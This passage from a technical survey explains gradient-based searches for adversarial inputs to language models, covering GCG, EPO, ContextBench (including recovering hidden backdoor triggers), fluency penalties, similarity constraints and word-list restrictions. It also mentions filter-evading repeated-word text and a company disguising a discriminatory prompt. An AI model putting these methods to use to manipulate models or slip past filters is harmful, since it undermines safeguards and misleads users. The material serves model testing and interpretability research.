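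One defence of these searches is that an unnatural input can show what a model has learned. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) made this case for their early method in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They moved embeddings along the gradient toward a chosen completion while keeping them close to real tokens. They compared the results to the pictures that researchers generate to study image classifiers. A picture optimised for "goldfish" has scales and fins but doesn't look like a photograph of a goldfish. If it showed only water, that would reveal that the classifier had learned to recognise the fish's surroundings. They said they weren't optimising for realistic inputs.

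Some evidence supports this view. The "wiki" tokens and the swap of Phoenix for Toronto both reflect associations that the models learned from text. Some unreadable prompts also work on models that the search never used. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of their Vicuna prompts to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original instructions. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of them, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Prompts that relied only on accidents in Vicuna's weights should rarely transfer like this. But some of the prompts contain readable pieces of the instruction, which would help with any model.

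It's less clear whether we can learn much from such strings about how a model handles ordinary text. In a 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues distinguished unreadable prompts from natural ones with high accuracy using a small part of the model's internal activity, so the models evidently process the two differently in some respects. However, switching off the features that distinguished them disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, so the researchers didn't find a separate mechanism for unreadable text.

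A successful search can be hard to interpret. Cherepanova and Zou tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They searched for prompts that would make it write each of 60 sentences containing facts from the books, and succeeded for 36% of them, compared with 66% for the original model. The model may have kept some of this knowledge, but a 20-token prompt can make these models write many sentences whether or not they know the content, and the prompt itself can supply some of the information. One could check this by running the same search on false sentences about Harry Potter that are as probable under the model as the true ones. If the search succeeded just as often on the false sentences, its success on the true ones would be little evidence of what the model remembers.

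The best-known discovery in Rumbelow and Watkins's post is easier to interpret because they confirmed it with proper queries. While studying how embeddings cluster, they kept finding odd tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". They asked models to repeat these tokens, a task with an obvious right answer. ChatGPT replied "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and GPT-3 models responded to some of the other tokens with evasions or insults. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that these tokens had entered the vocabulary from web text but hardly appeared in the training data. ChatGPT's behaviour had changed by mid-February 2023, apparently because OpenAI had patched it.

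A tester can treat an unreadable result for the box prompt in the same way. If removing one token at a time shows that the string depends mostly on "scarlet", the tester can ask, "The box holds a scarlet pen, a blue cup and a green key. What colour is the cup?" If the model answers "red", the string has led the tester to a real error. If it answers "blue", the string may only have shown that the model associates "scarlet" with "red", as any English speaker would.

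## Making the inputs fluent, and why fluency does not keep the task

A search returns unreadable strings because nothing in its score favours readable ones. The usual remedy is a fluency term, which, like the one in GBDA, penalises text to which a language model gives a low probability. It subtracts a multiple of the text's average surprise, the measure of fluency from the first section:

L(x) = s(x) − λ × (1/n) Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

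Here s(x) is the score for the target output, such as log p("red"), n is the number of tokens in the text, and λ is a weight the tester chooses. When λ is zero, readability has no effect on the search, and when λ is very large, the search produces predictable text regardless of the target.

Suppose a candidate swap turns "a green key" into "a pen key". A language model might give "green" a probability of 0.05 after "a" and "key" a probability of 0.002 after "a green", for a total surprise of 9.2. For "a pen key", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.00005, for a total of 14.5. The swap adds 5.3 to the total, but the box prompt has about 20 tokens, so the average rises by only 0.27. With λ = 1, the search would still make the swap if it raised log p("red") by more than 0.27. In a long prompt, one odd word therefore raises the average surprise only slightly, though a whole string of them raises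 it a lot.

The same formula can rank the inputs from the earlier list of places where a search might end up. The probabilities of "red" are as before, and the surprise values are also invented:

| Input | log p("red") | Average surprise | L with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | −3.22 | 2.5 | −5.72 |
| "green key" becomes "red key" | −0.60 | 2.6 | −3.20 |
| "the cup?" becomes "the pen?" | −0.03 | 2.5 | −2.53 |
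| The question becomes "Just say the word red." | −0.02 | 2.7 | −2.72 |
| An unreadable string | −0.01 | 9.0 | −9.01 |

The string drops from first place to last, but the question about the pen now comes first. It has both a better score and a lower surprise than the "red key" prompt, so it ranks higher whatever the value of λ. Changing λ only helps when the input the tester wants is the more fluent one.

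### EPO: several weights at once

The best weight on fluency varies between targets and is hard to predict. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) therefore searches with several weights at once. Its method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), extends GCG. The paper applies EPO to Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to find readable text that excites a chosen neuron or makes a chosen word the most likely continuation.

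EPO keeps a population of prompts, one for each weight. In the main experiments there were eight weights between 0.1 and 10, and each prompt started as 12 random tokens. Each step goes like this:

1. For each of the eight prompts, do a backward pass through the whole objective, including the fluency term. For every position, list the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
2. Make 32 altered copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from the lists.
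3. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their true scores and their surprise.
4. For each weight, keep the copy with the highest L. The same copy may win at several weights.

Suppose four copies have these scores and surprise values:

| Copy | Score | Surprise | L with λ = 0.1 | L with λ = 1 | L with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 4.1 | −4 | −85 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | −1 | −46 |
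| C | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | −2 | −38 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | −3 | −57 |

A wins at the lowest weight, B at the middle one and C at the highest. D never wins, because B has a better score and is more fluent. The copies that no other copy beats on both score and fluency form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, and the tester can choose from them after the search.

The search often got stuck, so every 30 steps EPO draws a weight at random, keeps only the prompt that does best at that weight, and rebuilds the population from it. The curve gets worse at first, but Thompson and colleagues report that within ten steps it is typically better than before the restart. A full run takes 300 steps. With a single prompt and a weight of zero, EPO is the same as GCG.

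Here are some points on the curve for the target "dog". The lead is the model's raw score for "dog" minus its raw score for the best other token, so a positive lead means "dog" is the most likely next token. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, is about 40 for typical 12-token pieces of Pythia's training text.

| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 |
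| "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" | 1.13 | 94 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| "canine reading Bh triv" and fragments of code | 4.62 | 18,840 |

The prompts get less readable as the lead grows, but the second one is close to English and produces "dog". Thompson and colleagues had to reject any prompt that contained the target word, because otherwise the search often repeated it. The ban didn't cover words with related meanings, so the search used "canine" and the French word for animals. For the box prompt, a ban on "red" would similarly leave "scarlet" and "crimson" available.

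Readable or nearly readable results can still be informative. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and even more strongly to EPO prompts that combined them. It also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", which a search through ordinary text would rarely turn up. But the results depended heavily on luck, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on this neuron.

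### ContextBench and help from a second model

EPO's prompts were fluent by the standards of earlier searches, but few people would write them. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tried to improve them with a second language model, and built a benchmark of 715 tasks to measure the results. The tasks come in three groups:

- In 205 tasks, the search has to activate a chosen feature, meaning a pattern in the model's internal activity that a separate network has picked out.
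- In 500 tasks, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model continues the story with a different word.
- In ten tasks, it has to recover the hidden trigger of a model that somebody has trained to misbehave when the trigger appears.

The benchmark measures elicitation by the feature's activation or by the target word's raw score compared with the original word's. It measures fluency by average surprise, and the main comparisons use only texts that score between 3 and 9. Very low values often come from repeating a word. To check this measure, five people rated the fluency of 80 rewritten sentences, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low surprise. The upper limit is generous, though, since an average surprise of 9 means a perplexity of about 8,100.

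Graham and colleagues tested two ways of adding a second model to EPO. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o generates more natural versions of the current prompts every 50 steps, and these go back into the search. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 steps, the method keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, plus some others chosen at random, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. Both methods can replace several words at once, which a search that swaps one token at a time cannot do.

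The table gives the average activation of the Gemma 2 2B features, counting only texts within the fluency range. A value of 1 equals the strongest activation in a large collection of ordinary text.

| Method | Average activation |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 |
| EPO | 3.11 |
| GCG | 2.11 |
| Strongest examples from ordinary text | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 |

The gradient searches did much better than GPT-4o, which had a description of each feature and some examples but no access to the model's internals. Adding a second model to EPO helped less. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features and EPO-Assist on 57%, but the EPO-Assist result is within the margin of error of 50%.

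Help from GPT-4o made more difference in the stories. About 40% of EPO's sentences fell within the fluency range, compared with 76% of EPO-Assist's and none of GCG's. EPO-Assist also moved the model further toward the target word than EPO in 69% of stories, although GPT-4o was not given that word. When GPT-4o was given the target and wrote the sentence by itself, it beat EPO in 87.5% of stories and EPO-Assist in 83%. For a tester who only wants a readable passage that leads to a given word, asking a capable model is evidently better than searching with gradients. As the helper, GPT-4o-mini produced more fluent sentences than GPT-4o, but they stayed less close to what the search had found and had a slightly smaller effect on average.

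The search can score highly on the stories without causing the model to make a mistake. In one story, Max checks the weather forecast, packs extra water and hikes up a steep trail, and the search has to make "injured" a more likely ending than "triumphant". EPO changed the preparations so that Max "chose unsuitable gear". This makes "injured" a sensible ending, so the model should give it a higher probability. The story task allows this, but the equivalent change in the box prompt would be painting the cup red.

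Some of the other solutions were less sensible. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories and found that EPO had put the target word into the sentence in eight of them, and EPO-Assist in two. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash" in the sense of hasty, but EPO wrote about shingles, fever and headache, which made the word more likely in the sense of a skin condition. In another story, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable".

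The hidden triggers give a clearer example of drift. Several models in this group answered science questions wrongly when a password appeared, and the search looked for the password by making wrong answers more likely. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never found a password of two or three tokens. Longer passwords pose the same problem as "red mug" in the earlier example, where neither word has an effect without the other.

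EPO sometimes got the model to answer wrongly without the password by changing the question. It put a new fill-in-the-blank question about atherosclerosis, diabetes and cancer in front of the original one, or added an instruction to name an alphabet and all its letters. A response to either addition counted as a wrong answer to the original question. Both additions are fairly readable, so a stronger fluency term would not necessarily have removed them.

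### ADAPT and the value of a fluency penalty

Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether fluency helps even when the only aim is to activate a feature. Their method, ADAPT, doesn't use a second model. It builds several groups of prompts from words that the target model itself considers likely, and keeps the groups separate so that one early success doesn't take over the search. It then alternates at random between gradient-based swaps and swaps drawn from the model's own predictions. The fluency penalty is small early on and grows during the search.

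On 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of features, than EPO on 79%, and than BEAST, a gradient-free search, on 84%. This comparison ignored fluency. GCG also beat EPO on 63% of features, but GCG ran six independent searches while EPO searched similar prompts at different fluency weights. ContextBench counted only fluent texts, so its better result for EPO doesn't contradict this.

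Cardoso and colleagues then added a fluency penalty to GCG, with weights from 0.3 to 9. Higher weights lowered the activations, so the penalty didn't help the search escape from poor solutions. For 60 features, three raters also scored from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed what the feature responds to. GCG's prompts scored about the same with a penalty of weight 1 as without one, while ADAPT's scored significantly higher. Prompts with a high activation tended to be easy to interpret even when they weren't fluent.

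A feature has a fixed location inside the model, so a strong activation is evidence that the search has found something relevant to it. The output "red" is not evidence that an input is relevant to the box prompt, because many unrelated inputs can also produce it. Good results without a fluency term are therefore less reassuring for a tester looking for wrong answers.

### Fluent text about something else

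Fluent text can be unrelated to the material that a model associates with it. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) attacked models that judge whether two texts match, for example whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a reply suits a conversation. Given one text, they searched for an unrelated one that the model would accept as a match.

The basic version used soft words and a beam search, and ignored readability. The fluent version builds a text from left to right. At each position, it starts from a language model's predictions for the next word and takes a few gradient steps toward words that raise the match score. It then tries the most likely words and keeps those with the best combination of match score and log probability, much like the objective above. The table shows how often each version succeeded:

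| Result | Basic version | Fluent version |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges two news sentences to mean the same | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Model judges two questions from Quora to mean the same | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Model ranks the text as the best reply in a chat | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| An irrelevant article containing the text ranks in the top ten | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Model picks the text as the best summary of an article | 99.4% | 30.4% |

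(The chat figures are for one of the two models tested, and the other gave similar results.)

Requiring fluency made the search harder, especially for articles and summaries, but it didn't bring the texts back to the topic. In one chat, a person said they had studied to be a vet and hadn't liked it, and the model's top reply was a text that began "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier". Such texts are hardly good English, but a language model rates them as fairly probable. For the news sentences, a filter strict enough to remove 90% of the fluent texts would also have removed 95% of the real sentences.

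Song and colleagues also found an easier way past such filters. Language models assign low surprise to repeated common words, so one version of the search limited part of each text to very frequent words. The resulting texts ended in long runs of "of of of" or "to to to", which made them less readable than before but harder for the filter to catch. A fluency term can therefore fail even to keep text readable, which is one reason ContextBench set a lower limit on surprise as well as an upper one.

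Song and colleagues forced the texts to be unrelated, so their study doesn't measure how often an ordinary search drifts off topic. They removed the original text's main words from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 words that the model rated closest to that text. This restriction also made the results useful as tests, because the two sentences had different meanings and a model that matched them was wrong. The fluency term alone could not have ensured this, since without the restriction the search could have produced a fluent, true paraphrase.

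A different mismatch can arise when a search optimises vectors and reads off the nearest words. Khashabi and colleagues found vectors that sorted news articles even though their nearest words described another task. In another example, the vectors rated film reviews on a five-point scale, but their nearest words formed a short piece of computer code. Their accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as the 50.3% average for vectors that were not required to stay near a chosen text. Staying near a correct description of the task was no better than staying near irrelevant text, reducing accuracy by an average of 1.6% compared with 1.5%.

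Khashabi and colleagues warn that, because of this, a search that multiplies a prompt's usefulness by the readability of its nearest words could return readable words unrelated to the prompt's effect. The logarithm of that product is a score plus a fluency term, as in the formula above. The researchers also describe how a company could exploit this to mislead customers, by showing them a harmless reading of a prompt that actually discriminates between job applicants.

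EPO and GCG avoid this mismatch because they run the model on real tokens. If EPO returns a sentence about a dog, the model produced its output from that sentence. But the search may still have replaced the tester's question with that sentence, and the fluency term doesn't compare the two.

### Requiring the new text to resemble the old

A similarity constraint does make that comparison. It can limit the distance between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement, or between the vectors that a sentence-encoding model produces for the whole text before and after the change. GBDA used a penalty on the second kind of distance. Many other attacks set a minimum similarity and reject any change that falls below it.

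In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether these thresholds preserve meaning. They examined TextFooler, which replaces words with supposed synonyms, and the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues. Neither uses gradients, but gradient searches can use the same constraints. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They avoided asking whether the passages were "similar", because people may say yes whenever only a few words differ.

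Raters gave TextFooler's changes an average of 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70, both below 4, which means "agree". One change replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in describing a film, and "ride" with "motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the change in 50% of TextFooler's passages and 32% of the genetic search's.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter until people agreed that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9, required 0.98 for the sentence vectors, and rejected new grammar errors. The success rate against BERT classifiers collapsed:

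| Texts | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Many of the earlier successes were therefore probably not model errors, though the stricter rules must also have removed some valid successes. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, success on the Yelp reviews was 74.6%, compared with 22.9% without the sentence limit and 5.8% without the grammar check. The choice of search mattered much less than the rules. Under the strict rules, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences and TextFooler's search on 10.6%, although the genetic search ran the model more than 100 times as often.

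In 2019, Michel and colleagues measured how similar limits affect a gradient search. They used the first-order estimate to replace three words in each sentence given to a translation model. One version of the search could use any word, another could use only the ten words with the nearest embeddings, and a third could use only misspellings, mostly made by swapping letters inside a word. The table shows the results for one model that translated from French to English. The similarity scores are based on the letter sequences that two texts share, and identical texts score 100.

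| Allowed replacements | Replacement for "pourquoi" ("why") | Similarity to the original French | Loss of translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | "construisant" ("building") | 74.3 | 25.6% |
| Ten nearest words | "interrogez" ("interrogate") | 77.6 | 15.2% |
| Misspellings | "puorquoi" | 86.6 | 23.6% |

Michel and colleagues count an attack as successful if it damages the translation more than the original, that is, if the last two columns add up to more than 100. Only the misspellings did this consistently across languages and models. Nearest neighbours preserved slightly more of the French than unrestricted swaps did, but caused much less damage. The comparison somewhat favours misspellings because they keep most of a word's letters. Nearest neighbours scored higher in Czech and German, though not in French, on a measure that accounts for synonyms.

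Misspellings such as "geren key" are a reasonable way to test a model, and they usually don't change the right answer. But they mostly measure how well the model copes with typos. They can't show whether a red key next to the blue cup would confuse it.

Training on examples whose meaning has changed also harms a model. Michel and colleagues trained a French translation model entirely on altered sentences paired with the original translations. Its score on normal text fell from 55.7 to 53.4 when the changes were unrestricted, but only to 55.6 when they were misspellings. Morris and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's original examples to the training data lowered a classifier's accuracy, while adding the stricter examples raised it slightly. For the box prompt, the equivalent mistake would be to change the cup to red and train the model to keep answering "blue".

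In *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, Yu and Rieser (2022) swapped words in questions about pictures. They required each changed question to have a similar meaning, correct grammar and, as a separate condition, the same right answer according to people. Their automatic search could only enforce approximations to these conditions, including a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.5 and a rule that the new word be the same part of speech as the old one. In some of their successful attacks, the model's answer changed without becoming wrong, for instance from "No pets or people" to "No". A tester therefore has to check the meaning of the answer as well as that of the question.

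### Why "red" can pass for "blue"

People use colour names in similar ways, writing about red cars and blue cars, so the names tend to have similar embeddings. But words that are used similarly can have different meanings. Morris and colleagues illustrate a change of meaning by turning Shakespeare's "summer's day" into a "winter's day". The new line is just as fluent, and the two seasons appear in much the same contexts.

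Some attacks, such as TextFooler, use embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. This should help separate "summer" from "winter" if the list of opposites includes them. It may do little to separate "red" from "blue", because they are neither synonyms nor opposites.

The invented embeddings from the first section put "blue" at (0.2, 0.9) and "red" at (0.8, 0.3), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.55. TextFooler's original limit of 0.5 would accept the swap and the stricter limit of 0.9 would reject it. But the strict limit would reject it everywhere in the prompt, including where it does no harm:

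| Change | Are the words similar? | Does it keep the question and its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "blue cup" to "red cup" | fairly | no, the answer becomes "red" |
| "blue box" to "red box", if the prompt gave the box a colour | fairly | yes |
| "the cup?" to "the mug?" | very | no, the box holds no mug |
| "green key" to "brass key" | less | yes |

A limit on word similarity compares only the old word with the new one, so it gives the same result for both swaps from "blue" to "red". Whether a swap is faithful depends on the word's role in the prompt. Comparing whole sentences takes the context into account, but the two versions of the box prompt differ in only one of about 20 words, so their vectors are likely to be close whichever colour changes.

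The similarity model can also make mistakes. Song and colleagues produced unrelated sentences that such models confidently matched, and a search that can raise its own similarity score may do the same. One precaution is to check the finished inputs with a different model. Of the fluent news sentences that fooled their BERT model, 41% also fooled another copy of BERT with different random settings, but none fooled RoBERTa, a related model with separate initial training.

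A fluency term mainly blocks one of the three ways to leave the task, the unreadable string with no right answer, and repetitive text can still get past it. The search can still change the question so that "red" becomes correct, or request or supply the word, because "What colour is the pen?" and "Just say the word red" are ordinary English. Similarity constraints make both kinds of change harder, but a loose limit still allows changes to the cup's colour, and a strict one also rules out harmless changes to the key. To allow a red key but not a red cup, the tester has to specify which words may change.

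## Restricting the search to one category of words, such as colour names

A tester can specify which words the search may change and what may replace them, so that it can make the key red but can't change the question. For the box prompt, the search could fill each blank in this template with a colour name: "The box holds a ___ pen, a ___ cup and a ___ key. What colour is the cup?"

A category restriction limits a slot to a fixed list of words of one kind. Allowing only colour names excludes the unreadable strings, the question about the pen and "Just say the word red", because none of them fits the template. Whichever colours the search picks, the task is still to name the cup's colour as stated in the prompt.

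Using a gradient also saves less computation when the word list is short. Nobody seems to have published a gradient search limited to colour names, so the colour search here is a worked example with invented scores and isn't evidence of a benefit.

### One step of the search

The tester first fixes the sentence, marks the slots and lists the allowed words. A natural list is the eleven basic English colour names: black, white, grey, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. The search then repeats these steps:

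1. Run the model on the current prompt and do one backward pass.
2. At each slot, compute the first-order estimate for the listed words only, and rank them.
3. Run the model on the best few swaps to get their true outputs.
4. Work out the right answer for each altered prompt, and keep the prompt on which the model comes closest to a wrong answer.

The search stops when the model actually gives a wrong answer. In the earlier example, where "pen" and "lamp" had the best estimates for replacing "green", neither word would be on the list. "Yellow" would come first, and it also had the best true score. With three slots there are 30 possible single swaps, compared with about a million when any token may change.

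The restriction is separate from the search method. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, divide this kind of test into four parts: the allowed changes, extra constraints on them, a goal to optimise and a search method. They used greedy search to find synonyms and typos that left a model's output almost unchanged. For the colour prompt, a tester could replace gradient search with random or exhaustive search and keep the other three parts.

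Listing the allowed words works better than banning the unwanted ones. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a search that adds five tokens to an image generator's prompt to change what the picture shows. When the researchers blocked the exact target word, the search used a synonym or spelled the word out in smaller tokens, just as effectively. A search limited to a list of eleven colour names cannot use a synonym such as "scarlet" in place of "red", because the list does not include it.

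### Comparing the target with the current right answer

The template keeps the question intact, but the search can still make "red" correct by painting the cup red. The score therefore has to compare the target with the right answer for the prompt as it now stands:

m(x) = z(target) − z(a(x))

Here x is the altered prompt, a(x) is its right answer, and z is the model's raw score for a word. The difference between two words' raw scores equals the difference between their log probabilities. If m(x) is above zero, the model scores the target higher than the right answer. If the target is the right answer, m(x) is zero, so a red cup never counts as an error. But zero is still higher than the original prompt's negative value of m, so the search should also reject any swap that makes the cup red.

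The table uses invented probabilities to compare this score with two simpler ones. The first is log p("red") alone, and the second compares "red" with "blue", the right answer to the original prompt.

| Change | Right answer | log p("red") | "red" against "blue" | "red" against the current right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | blue | −3.22 | −3.11 | −3.11 |
| "green key" to "red key" | blue | −0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
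| "blue cup" to "red cup" | red | −0.02 | 5.28 | 0 |
| "blue cup" to "white cup" | white | −3.00 | 1.61 | −2.87 |

Both simpler scores rank the red cup first. The comparison with "blue" also ranks the white cup above the red key, even though the model correctly answers "white". The model gives "blue" a low probability because nothing in the prompt is blue any more. The red key is the only real error in the table, and only the last column ranks it first.

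If any wrong colour is acceptable, the tester can replace z(target) with the highest score among the wrong colours. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, used the same comparison with the sign reversed, subtracting the highest score among the wrong letters from the score of the right letter.

Recomputing the answer complicates the gradient. At the pen and key slots the right answer stays the same, so one backward pass through m(x) gives the usual estimates. At the cup slot, replacing "blue" with another colour v also replaces "blue" with v in the formula. The estimate for that swap is:

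m(new) ≈ [z(red) + g(red) · (e(v) − e(blue))] − [z(v) + g(v) · (e(v) − e(blue))]

Here g(red) and g(v) are the gradients of the scores for "red" and for v, and e is a word's embedding. The search needs a separate gradient for each colour's score, so it takes eleven backward passes instead of one. The estimates may also be poor, because the answer depends most on the cup's colour. A simpler solution is to fix the cup's colour, so that the right answer stays the same during a search, then search the other slots and repeat for each of the ten colours other than red.

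### Three slots, and eight

Eleven colours in three slots give 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 prompts, including the original. They fall into three groups:

- In 121 prompts the cup is red, so "red" is correct.
- In 210 the cup has another colour, but the pen, the key or both are red. If the model answers "red", it has probably picked the colour of the wrong object.
- In the remaining 1,000, nothing is red, so the model would have to produce a colour that the prompt doesn't mention.

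A tester can run all 1,331 combinations. Each run gives the scores of all eleven colours, so the same runs also test every other target. If the model makes no errors, the tester knows that no combination of these colours in this sentence causes one, which a gradient search that finds nothing cannot establish.

The number of prompts grows quickly if the box holds more coloured objects. The times below assume a model that handles 100 short prompts per second:

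| Colour slots | Prompts | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,331 | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 161,051 | 27 minutes |
| 6 | 1,771,561 | 5 hours |
| 8 | 214,358,881 | 25 days |

With eight slots, using the gradient can start to save computation. Any one prompt allows 80 single swaps. Testing them all takes 80 runs, while a backward pass and a shortlist of ten take about as much computation as 13 runs. But 80 runs take less than a second at this speed, and testing every swap is sure to find the best one. The tester could even try all 2,800 ways of changing two colours at once, which would catch pairs that matter only together, like the "red mug" in the earlier example. A gradient would save more with a larger model or a longer list.

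Random sampling is another alternative to gradient search. If one prompt in 1,000 produces an error, 3,000 random prompts have a 95% chance of including one. If only one in ten million does, about 21 of the 214 million prompts produce an error, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 30 million random runs, or three and a half days. A gradient search might find one much faster if the score rises gradually as the prompt gets closer to one that fails, but the gradient will probably be of little use if the score barely changes until the last colour is in place.

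Older models made so many mistakes on this kind of task that testers could find errors without a search. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of questions about coloured objects correctly, according to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). It had trouble choosing the right colour over the others in the text. When the researchers adjusted parts of the model so that it paid less attention to the wrong colours, its performance rose sharply. This suggests that the colours of the other objects are sensible words to change. A current model would presumably get nearly all three-object prompts right, so a tester would need more objects or a more complicated description to find errors.

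### Published searches over word lists

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to directly comparing a restricted gradient search with an unrestricted one. It gave each word in a text its own list of possible replacements, which could include misspellings, synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and words that BERT represents similarly in the same context. With all three sources combined, the lists averaged about 12 words. Like PEZ, the method rounds a continuous vector to a real word, but it chooses only from the words on the list.

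They compared this with a word-level version of HotFlip, which they describe as allowing any word in the vocabulary. These are the results for a BERT classifier that rates Yelp reviews from one to five stars:

| Allowed replacements | Any wrong rating | A chosen wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
| Any word (HotFlip) | 71.5% | 24.0% |
| Misspellings | 42.4% | 9.3% |
| WordNet synonyms | 84.6% | 69.3% |
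| Similar words in context | 91.3% | 79.7% |
| All three lists | 97.6% | 93.8% |

A shorter list can't contain more solutions than the whole vocabulary, apart from some misspellings, so much of the improvement must come from how the methods search. Short lists may help by removing distant words with misleading estimates, but HotFlip and SemAttack also differ in other ways, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. A badly matched list can also do much worse than HotFlip. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the synonym lists caused a wrong answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HotFlip and 90.2% for the words similar in context.

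The word changes mostly preserved the reviews' meaning. In one complaint about sales staff, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" changed the model's predicted rating from most negative to most positive. When people had to choose between the true rating and the attack's target rating, they chose the true one 93.9% of the time for altered reviews and 95.6% for the originals, in a sample of 50 each.

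These lists keep the right answer fixed because each replacement means roughly the same as the original word. With colour names, we know the right answer only because the template shows which object each colour describes.

Searches in other fields use restrictions of other kinds:

- *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) starts from a template such as "A photo of a" followed by an object. A language model proposes words that could come next, and the gradient search uses only those proposals. This is probably the nearest relative of the colour search, although the list isn't limited to one category.
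- *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) discusses gradient searches that choose a variable in a program and a new name for it. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, so most questions about it keep their right answers. The method works only when one value replaces another, not when the change involves a whole sequence.
- *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* limits one version of its search to whole English words, since unrestricted search returned text that was hard to translate only because it was nonsense. This is a much looser rule than a category, and it doesn't protect any particular question.

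*Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) uses stricter categories but no gradient. It tests models that identify the relation between two named things in a sentence, by replacing a name with a random one of either the same type or a different type. For example, a sentence about employment usually still makes sense when another company replaces the original one, but not when a date does. Comparing the two kinds of swap shows how much a model relies on the type of a name.

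### Acronyms and one-token nouns

The clearest published example of a gradient search within one category concerns acronyms. García-Carrasco and colleagues first studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WV", the model should write "Z". They used rare combinations like this so that the model couldn't have memorised the answer.

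Eight of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another, accounted for most of its performance on the acronym task. Four of the eight, including head 10.10, attended mainly to the first letter of the relevant word and copied it into the acronym. The model was generally good at this task, giving the right letter a raw score that was on average 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong letter.

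In a second paper, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for nouns on which the model fails. Their gradient search could change only the third word, and only to another noun that is a single token. The right answer is the first letter of the new noun, so a failure is a real mistake even if the three nouns sound odd together.

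The one-token rule also makes the task different from the one in the first paper, where each noun consisted of two tokens and the first was just its capital letter, as in "C" and "ane". The model could copy that letter directly. A single-token noun doesn't show its spelling, so the model has to have learned which letter it starts with. This is presumably harder, and it gives the search more errors to find.

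Nouns beginning with A and S were overrepresented among the 1,000 failures the search collected, which suggested where to look inside the model. García-Carrasco and colleagues then found that head 10.10, one of the four that copy letters, favoured the letter Q. Few English nouns begin with Q, X or U, so a preference for Q will rarely help. For the same reason, they had left out acronyms containing those letters in the first paper, so Q could appear in those tests only as a wrong answer.

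The restricted search worked well here because it used valid queries and led to a specific fault in the model. An unrestricted search could have replaced the noun with a fragment of code, which has no agreed first letter. But the restricted search might have found the same fault without the gradient.

With only one slot to fill, trying every noun would have taken little compute. The paper doesn't give the number of nouns on its list, but the first paper started from a public list of 6,775 common nouns. Even if all of them had been single tokens, testing them in one prompt would take 6,775 runs of a small model on about a dozen tokens. Testing them in 1,000 different prompts would take fewer than seven million runs, which modern hardware can handle easily for a model of this size.

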